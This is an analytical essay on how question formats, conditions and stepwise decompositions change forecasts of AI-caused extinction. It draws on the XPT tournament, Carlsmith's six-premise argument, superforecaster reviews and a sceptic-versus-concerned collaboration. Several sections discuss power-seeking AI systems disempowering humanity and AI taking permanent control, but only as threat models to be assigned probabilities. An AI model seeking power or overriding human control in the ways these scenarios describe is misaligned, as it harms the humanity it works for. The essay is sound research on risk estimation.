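*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov, Ezra Karger and colleagues, provides the most detailed comparison outside AI. The study recruited 1,147 people online and included five surveys of forecasting questions. One question asked for the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on 31 May 2024. In the probability format, participants divided 100% among five ranges, from below 80 roubles to 95 or more. In the quantile format, they named a rate that they thought had a 5% chance of being at or above the actual rate, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. The quantile format corresponds to fixed-probability questions, and the probability format is roughly like fixed-year questions, with ranges in place of years.

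Quantile answers were much better at showing who was a good forecaster. Participants' accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 in the probability format. Accuracy in the middle three surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys for quantiles, and 17% for probabilities. Cronbach's alpha measures how far people who do well on one question also do well on the others, and normally runs from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for sets of six quantile questions, and from 0.06 to 0.56 for the same sets in the probability format.

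A format can be reliable in this sense without being accurate. If it made everyone's dates ten years too early, it could still rank forecasters well. Part of the advantage may also come from the scoring. The team had to use a different accuracy score for each format, and in its simulations the score for probabilities was sometimes perfect for a poor forecaster who had made an extreme guess and got lucky. *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, an older study of stock forecasts, had the same problem, because the two kinds of answer need different measures of miscalibration.

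The quantile format was also harder to understand. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports in its abstract that errors and signs of confusion were more frequent with this format. The five numbers should rise from the 5% answer to the 95% answer, but some people gave them in reverse order. Others gave numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if they were rating how likely each line was.

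The results for exchange rates don't show how people would handle a date format for an event that may never happen, such as AI causing human extinction. There will certainly be some exchange rate on 31 May, so every quantile has an answer.

### When the honest answer is "never"

This problem has already appeared in a mild form in surveys about HLMI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a fixed-probability survey of 170 people, mostly AI researchers and philosophers of AI, from 2012 and 2013. For each probability, respondents picked a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". The share who ticked "never" was 1.2% at the 10% level, 4.1% at the 50% level and 16.5% at the 90% level.

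Respondents who tick "never" at 90% are saying only that the probability will always stay below 90%, so someone who thinks there is an 85% chance of HLMI eventually arriving should tick it. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes another poll, by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, which asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. In that poll, 25% chose "never", but because the question didn't name a probability, we can't tell how certain they were.

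Analysts also have to decide how to count "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages, so their median date of 2075 for a 90% chance describes only people who believed the probability would ever get that high. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, which doesn't affect their averaged curves but badly distorts the mean of the dates. Adamczewski found that the median answer for a 90% chance of full automation was 100 years, while the mean was about a million years. One "never" in every hundred answers would be enough to produce a mean that high.

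If a survey asked when the probability of extinction would reach a given level, the usual answer would be "never". The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline. At least half of the respondents to that question therefore answered 5% or less, and they would have had to write "never" for all three of the survey's standard probabilities, the lowest of which is 10%. The median date would have been "never" at every level, and the answers would not have shown whether these people put the risk at 5% or at one in a billion.

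This may be why no published study appears to have randomly assigned people to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues used both formats to ask about narrow tasks, HLMI and occupations, but not extinction. Their 100-year extinction question changed the deadline but still asked for a percentage, and the XPT asked for percentages by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The doubling of the time to HLMI shows that this kind of format change can affect AI researchers' answers, but it can't be used to correct their extinction estimates.

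A workable version would need to ask respondents first for the probability that AI ever causes extinction and then, supposing that it does, for the year by which there is a 50% chance that it has happened. Answers of 5% and 2080 would imply a 2.5% probability of extinction by 2080, which researchers could compare with the answers of a second group asked directly for the probability by 2080. Asking when the probability reaches much smaller values, such as 0.1% and 1%, would also reduce the number of "never" answers, but respondents could anchor on those values.

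### The tournament's percentages as dates

Converting the XPT's medians into dates shows how differently the same beliefs can look. The conversion needs an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, and the simplest is that it stays the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the probability of extinction within t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^t.

The tournament took place in 2022, 78 years before 2100. The domain experts' estimate of 3% for P(78) implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,600, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 1 in 20,500. The formula then gives the year in which each group's cumulative risk reaches any chosen level.

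| Cumulative risk of extinction by AI | Domain experts (3% by 2100) | Superforecasters (0.38% by 2100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2290 | about 4180 |
| 50% | about 3800 | about 16,200 |
| 90% | about 7900 | about 49,200 |

These dates would probably surprise the people who gave the percentages. An expert who puts the risk at 3% this century may well think it deserves urgent attention, yet "a 10% chance by 2290" sounds like a distant problem. The superforecasters' 10% date, 4180, is more than 2,000 years away, and few people would claim to know anything about AI that far ahead. If asked for a date directly, many in both groups would surely have written "never" or given a different date.

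Stating the estimates as dates also turns a disagreement of 2.6 percentage points into one of almost 1,900 years, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Much of that strangeness comes from the assumption of constant risk. It implies that AI will almost certainly kill everyone eventually, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up to almost 100% if it never ends. Many people who worry about AI instead expect most of the danger to fall in the decades when superintelligence first appears. If humanity gets through that period, the risk may drop to almost nothing. An expert who thinks this way could give a probability of 3% by 2100 and 4% for all time, so there would be no date by which they put the probability at 10%.

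Others expect the risk to grow. If the yearly risk doubled every 20 years from 2022, the experts' 3% would reach 10% in about 2134 and the superforecasters' 0.38% in about 2194. The gap between the two groups' dates would shrink from almost 1,900 years to 60, because an eightfold difference in risk is three doublings, which take 20 years each.

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project seem to have expected more danger later. At a constant rate, their estimate of 0.1% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3% in 1,000 years, far below the 30% they gave for a wider set of bad outcomes over that period.

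A forecaster who gives a 3% probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 could think the probability reaches 10% by 2134, by 2290 or never. Researchers have to ask about more than one year to find out which.

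## Conditional questions and estimates built from steps

A forecaster who gives a percentage for 2100 is answering two questions at once: whether anyone will build AI advanced enough to be a threat by then, and how likely a catastrophe is if they do. If C stands for the catastrophe and A for the arrival of advanced AI before the deadline, then

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A).

P(C | A) is the conditional probability of C, assuming that A happens. The term after the plus sign is the risk that remains if nobody builds advanced AI, for instance because an army lets a much cruder system control nuclear weapons. If that term is small, the overall probability is roughly the conditional probability multiplied by the probability that advanced AI arrives.

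Suppose two forecasters agree that advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives before then. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive by 2100, and the other thinks 8%, so their overall estimates are 16% and 1.6%. If both also see a 0.1% risk without advanced AI, the estimates become 16.02% and 1.69%, still almost ten times apart. Someone who saw only the overall estimates could easily think the two disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, when they disagree only about how likely it is to arrive by 2100.

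The XPT's own questions about extinction had no such condition. In a survey afterwards, though, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the economy just as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who took this survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without it. Among the domain experts it was 6% compared with 2%, though only about twenty of them answered. (The conditional question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, which may have raised the answers a little.)

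The condition narrowed the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so they seem to disagree about the danger of AGI as well as its timing. With the same condition and a deadline of 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

### Three figures from one person

Some questions add a second condition, that nobody intervenes. Someone might think there is a 70% chance of advanced AI by 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance that governments impose strict limits on it. They put the risk of catastrophe at 40% without those limits and 5% with them. They should answer 40% when asked about the risk "if no one intervenes", and 22.5%, the average of 40% and 5%, when asked about the risk "if advanced AI is built". If the question sets no condition, they should answer about 16%, which is 70% of 22.5%.

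A person with one set of beliefs could honestly give all three answers, and any of them could appear on social media as that person's p(doom). Published figures also rest on different assumptions. The Harvard audience answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely without interference, AI Impacts' five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and the XPT's medians of 3% and 0.38% are conditional on neither. If a chart ranks such figures from optimistic to pessimistic, their order depends partly on these assumptions.

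If the person in the example were 95% sure that governments would step in, their answer to "if no one intervenes" would still be 40%, but their overall estimate would fall below 5%.

### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey included an early conditional question about catastrophe. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that it "will at some point exist". Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

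This average depends heavily on who replied. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, and 115 of those had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence or the philosophy of AI. The average was 24% among those from the general intelligence conferences and 18% among those from the philosophy conference group, but 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Weighting each group equally would have given an overall average of 14%.

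The condition probably added little to the 18%. More than four in five respondents named a year by which they thought machine intelligence was at least 90% likely, so removing the condition should lower their probability of a catastrophe by no more than a tenth of its value. The condition would matter far more if the question set an early deadline.

The paper's abstract also changes the condition. The question assumed only machines that match people in most jobs, and on average respondents gave a 62% chance that far more capable machines would follow within 30 years. But the abstract first says that experts expect superintelligence to follow within 30 years, and then that they see about a one in three chance of "this development" turning out bad or extremely bad. A reader would naturally take the one in three as the risk from superintelligence.

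The answer format also limited respondents, who picked each probability from a menu in steps of 1%. The smallest answer above zero was 1%, so nobody could have given the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. But rounding to the nearest step moves an answer by at most half a percentage point, so it can't explain an average of 18%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can split P(C | A) further, into a chain of events that would each have to happen. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power would help them. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070,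 and he gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

- Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
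- The problem grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The event is wider than extinction but narrower than "catastrophe caused by AI", because it leaves out disasters in which humans misuse an obedient system, so the 5% can't be set directly against the XPT's figures.

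Carlsmith calls the result unstable. When he used low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%. He published no new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. The changes needn't have been large, since raising the first five probabilities from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the product.

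### The superforecasters' answers to the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to judge the six premises. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, answered on their own. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the larger group gave its final answers in May 2023. The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's original figures. Each running product is the probability that every premise up to that point is true.

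| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
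| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters also estimated the probability that all six premises are true, and their median was 1%. That is about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for the individual steps, even though both figures describe the same event. If the change of format caused this difference, its effect would be nearly as large as the eightfold gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

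However, medians can be inconsistent like this even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probability of each step in a two-step chain. One gives 20% and 60%, another gives 60% and 20%, and the third gives 20% for both. Their products are 12%, 12% and 4%, so the median overall estimate is 12%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%.

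The mismatch went the other way in September 2022, when the median answers to the steps multiplied to about 0.9% and the median overall estimate was 0.3%. If splitting the question into steps reliably lowered this group's estimates, the product should have been the lower figure both times. The comparison between 1% and 0.2% is therefore weak evidence of a format effect.

Individual answers are a better guide, and Carlsmith published them for the first round. Seventeen people gave both a usable number for every step and an overall number, not counting one person whose two sets of answers Carlsmith averaged. For 13 of the 17, the overall number equals the product of their steps, apart from rounding. Three gave an overall number higher than the product, and one gave a lower one, 12% instead of 16%.

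Most respondents probably multiplied their probabilities for the six premises and wrote down the result. If so, their overall figures were not direct estimates and are not evidence that the two methods agree. The survey did ask whether the product differed from the probability they would have given directly. But by then they had already worked through the premises, and it must be hard to say what one would have guessed without them.

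Good Judgment also asked the group some simpler questions. The median forecasts were 40% for AGI by 2070 and, if AGI arrives by then, 6% for humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% probability of such a catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that arrives by 2070. A journalist could report this group's estimate of the risk as 6%, 2.4%, 1% or 0.2%. Part of the spread comes from the different deadlines and conditions, and only the 1% and 0.2% figures refer to the same event.

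The definition of "advanced AI" also affects the estimate. The group gave an 80% chance that systems of Carlsmith's kind would become feasible by 2070, but only 40% that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he isn't sure the difference justifies so large a gap. Anyone who multiplied the 6% by the 80% instead of the 40% would mistakenly double the overall estimate.

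### Do long chains push estimates down?

Some critics think the structure of Carlsmith's argument guarantees a low answer. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the general practice of listing the stages an outcome must pass through, giving each a probability and multiplying them. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage 50%, which comes to about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same numbers implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

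Trump won the nomination, but one upset doesn't show that the method usually gives probabilities that are too low. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky picked this one after the forecast had started to look bad. His reasons for expecting a bias are more persuasive than the example.

One problem with multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is that people don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent at handling dangerous AI. A competent world fails each of two safety tests 10% of the time, and an incompetent one 90% of the time. The chance of failing the first test is 50%. A world that has failed it is probably incompetent, so the chance of failing the second is 82%, and the chance of failing both is 41%. Someone who forgets to update would multiply 50% by 50%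 and get 25%.

Carlsmith's premises make this mistake easy, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is presumably one that handles AI badly. Two of the superforecasters may have made an even simpler version of it. One gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and then 5% overall, although this person's six steps multiply to 0.007%. Those answers make sense if they are the overall chances of reaching each step, rather than the chances of each step given the earlier ones. Another gave 15% and 10% for the last two premises and 15% overall, although the steps multiply to 0.4%. For these two people, multiplying the steps probably did produce a number far below what they believed.

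Yudkowsky also argues that people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely. If someone believes that each of six steps is 95% likely but writes 80% because 95% sounds overconfident, the product drops from 74% to 26%. The superforecasters don't seem to have reached their low product this way. Leaving out one person who gave several answers in words, 37 of their 120 step probabilities in the first round were at most 5% or at least 95%, and 20 of those were at least 95%. In the final round, the product was low mostly because they gave disempowerment 5%, which may be wrong. Replacing that with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the product from 0.2% to 1.7%.

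Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report show that a chain of steps can also produce very high estimates. To check for bias, Carlsmith had rewritten his argument with three premises and given them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thinks even this is too low, partly because he made the estimates quickly and didn't properly allow for the bias that Yudkowsky describes. A bias in the method may explain some of the gap between 5% and 77%, but since both men used the same three steps, most of it must come from their different views of AI.

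Another objection is that catastrophe could arrive by a route that isn't on the list. Carlsmith agrees, and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, because he would be much less worried if one of his premises were false. However, missing routes shouldn't explain the mismatch in the superforecasters' figures, because their overall question also required all six premises to be true.

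In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland makes what may be the most important criticism, that Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while Lifland would rather ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If someone lists six things that must all go wrong and gives each 80%, the risk is 26%. If they list six things that must all go right and give each 80%, the chance of safety is 26% and the risk is 74%. So a habit of giving middling probabilities lowers the estimated risk in Carlsmith's framing and raises it in Lifland's.

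Carlsmith did write a "positive" version of his argument, but it doesn't test this. The positive version replaces each premise with its opposite, so that humanity is safe if any one of the new statements is true. Its probabilities are the original ones subtracted from 100%, so they give the same 5% risk. He also admits that by then he had become used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

Defenders of stepwise estimates reply that direct guesses also have biases, which are harder to see. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that chains of steps raise a real concern but says that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires. A good example is that professional forecasters rated an invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations as more likely than the break alone.

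Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's worst example was Kaufman's stepwise estimate for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replies that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks building such a model makes people consider each step and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. That seems fair for plans like cryonics, where every step has to succeed. But it doesn't settle which framing to use for AI, because a plan for keeping AI safe can also go wrong at many points.

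The superforecasters' answers support the defenders on one point. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to each of the first three premises, and the product of those three was twice his. They were more doubtful than he was that power-seeking systems would do enormous damage and that humanity would fail to stop them. A reader who knew only that Carlsmith said 5% and the superforecasters said 1% would probably have guessed that the superforecasters doubted such powerful AI was coming, or thought it would be easy to make safe. The superforecasters also gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics, not forecasting. Without that premise, the products would have been 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a tenfold difference instead of a 25-fold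 one.

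## Experts and superforecasters answering the same questions

Carlsmith was one person, and he made his estimates two years before the superforecasters gave their final answers to his premises. The XPT allows a better comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same written questions on one platform, in the same months of 2022, and both groups gave their estimates of the risk from AI as percentages.

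### How the tournament worked

According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This is a mistake, because Hadshar's own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters.

On questions about AI, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists among the 80 experts. Thirty of them answered the question about catastrophe and 29 the one about extinction. The other experts worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI risk as a priority. The experts' 3% is therefore the median of about 30 people, some of whom were probably already worried about extinction, and it would be a mistake to quote it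 as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams, which discussed the questions and agreed on a team forecast. Each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median, reasons to forecast higher or lower, and the points its members couldn't agree on. The experts and superforecasters exchanged views only in the later stages. By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many experts missed at least part of that exchange.

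Because forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the most accurate forecaster, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and they scored better the closer those predictions were. This rewards honest personal forecasts only indirectly, because the score depends on participants' predictions of other people's forecasts.

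People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. The experts' figure was below the median for all superforecasters. Hadshar thinks this could justify giving more weight to low estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the distant future well, but there is little evidence yet on whether they do. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

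Another reason for caution is that Karger and colleagues found strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. If people tend to assume that others share their opinions, someone with an unusually high estimate will score badly at predicting the forecasts of a mostly sceptical crowd, whether or not the estimate is right.

### The gap at different dates

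The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or reduce the global population below 5,000". With eight billion people alive, that means fewer than one survivor per 1.6 million people. An AI disaster that left 100,000 people alive would not count, even if their situation were hopeless. The threshold for a catastrophe was the death of 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

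| Outcome caused by AI | By | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |

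In one of the organisers' own summaries, Hadshar writes that the experts' estimates of risk by 2100 are around four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and around ten times for extinction, but the medians in the same post give ratios of 5.6 and 7.9.

The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians grows as the probabilities shrink. It is less than 6 for catastrophe by 2100, the most likely of the six events, and 200 for extinction by 2030, the least likely. The experts' highest median is 600 times their lowest, while the superforecasters' highest is more than 21,000 times their lowest. The gap in percentage points shrinks with the probabilities, to only 0.02 points for extinction by 2030.

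Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of this gap. One XPT question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If extinction by 2030 requires AGI, that difference alone would make the experts' estimate nine times the superforecasters'. A factor of about 22 would remain, either because the experts think AGI is more dangerous once it exists or because the two groups use very small numbers differently.

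The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did and have been more accurate so far, though both groups underestimated the pace. On four AI benchmarks that resolved by mid-2025, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But across all the resolved questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, so these results don't show which group's estimate of extinction risk is better.

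The groups also differ on how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate suggests that the typical expert thinks about one in five AI catastrophes by 2050 would cause extinction, while the typical superforecaster thinks one in 24 would. By 2100 the figures are one in four and one in six. These ratios are only a rough guide, since the two medians may come from different people. Teams that gave low estimates argued that killing everybody would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to put in the effort to hunt them down. This argument depends on the threshold of 5,000 survivors, and it would be much weaker if the question had asked about the end of civilisation.

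The superforecasters gave AI extinction a low probability but still thought the danger important. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear war, only when they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks. The two groups agreed much more on these priorities than on the probabilities, but their answers can't be converted into probabilities because they also depend on how neglected each risk is.

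### The spread within each group

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Grilo expressed all the participants' answers about extinction by AI as yearly risks. Converted back to total risks by 2100, the middle 90% of the non-zero answers run from about 1 in a million to about 37%. That is a range of nearly 400,000-fold, while the two medians differ eightfold. The lowest non-zero answer was 1 in 100 billion and the highest about 92%. Even among the AI experts, most answers were spread between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

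Seven forecasters (about 4%) answered exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. This is surprising because superforecasters are chosen for their skill with probabilities, and no evidence available in 2022 could have ruled out the event completely. Grilo calls the answers nonsensical but supposes that these people meant "astronomically low". The form didn't force them to round to zero, since another person entered 1 in 100 billion.

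Leaving answers of zero out of an average of log-odds removes about 7% of the superforecasters but hardly any experts. This raises the superforecasters' average more than the experts' and makes the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

The medians can change substantially when a few people leave the sample. Among the 78 superforecasters and 21 experts who also completed the survey after the tournament, the medians were 0.225% and 2% respectively, instead of 0.38% and 3%. The ratio between the groups barely changed, so the existence of a gap seems more certain than the value of either median.

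The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some people may see the world as more fragile than others do, or be more willing to give a large number when a question mentions extinction. Either way, part of the disagreement about AI is probably not specific to AI.

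### The same forecasters asked for a year

The XPT also asked participants in what year humanity would go extinct from any cause. The same people had given percentages for extinction from any cause by 2100, so their answers can be compared across the two formats.

| Extinction from any cause | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Year by which it is 5% likely | 2080 | 2250 |
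| Year by which it is 50% likely | 6261 | 15,000 |

(The years come from all the experts in the tournament, not only those in a particular field.)

The top two rows are consistent with each other. People who see a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 should expect the risk to reach 5% a little earlier, and their answer of 2080 is about right. The superforecasters put the risk at 1% by 2100, so they should give a much later year for 5%, and they do. These forecasters weren't randomly assigned to a format, and some may have worked out one answer from the other. The year question also defined humans broadly enough to include distant descendants. Still, the comparison showed no large inconsistency, although it could have.

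The bottom row shows how the groups expect the risk to change. If yearly risk stayed constant, extinction would become 50% likely by about 2900 under the experts' estimates and by about 7400 under the superforecasters'. Both groups gave dates thousands of years later than these, which suggests that many participants expect the danger to fall after a hazardous period. Williams lists this idea, often called the "time of perils", among the points on which the teams disagreed.

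### A follow-up with people who strongly disagree

Critics suggested that discussion in the XPT might have changed so few minds because the two sides didn't engage with each other enough, or because the tournament lacked people able to make the case for AI risk well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to test these explanations. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to identify what would change their minds.

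The organisers chose 11 people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had argued their case well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group.

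The organisers left out anyone with an estimate between 1% and 10%, which guaranteed a large gap. The project is therefore useful for studying the disagreement, but it cannot show how large the disagreement is in general. Two of the sceptics were experts, so the project was also not a second comparison of experts with superforecasters.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the project defined as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". To count as unrecoverable, a collapse had to start before 2100 and last at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars.

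This definition is wider than the XPT's extinction question but narrower than what many people mean by the term. If AI systems took permanent control and kept a large human population in comfort, the outcome would not count because the economy would be far too big. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project because they had come to think such a takeover more likely and a catastrophe, as defined, less likely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary called the focus on extinction misleading and said they considered extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

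Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing growing attention from governments and the public. One sceptic's estimate rose only because they had mistyped the original figure, which is easy to do with several zeros after the decimal point.

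Each side could list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Both also expected very capable AI. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important areas. But when the organisers asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering never. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before the systems came into wide use.

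The groups disagreed even more about economic growth. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that only AI that people could control would produce so much wealth. This may be why the XPT's domain experts, in the survey after the tournament, put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3% assuming such growth, half their figure assuming AGI. The superforecasters gave the same figure for both.

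Participants also framed the problem in different ways, even though they were all given the same wording. Several sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and three called this their most important disagreement with the other side. A concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith and Lifland argued over the same two framings, but here the question itself used neither.

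### Wider outcomes over a longer period

The organisers also asked about less extreme outcomes. One was AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. Another question covered any of three bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. Participants gave a probability for each of several periods up to the year 3023.

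| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

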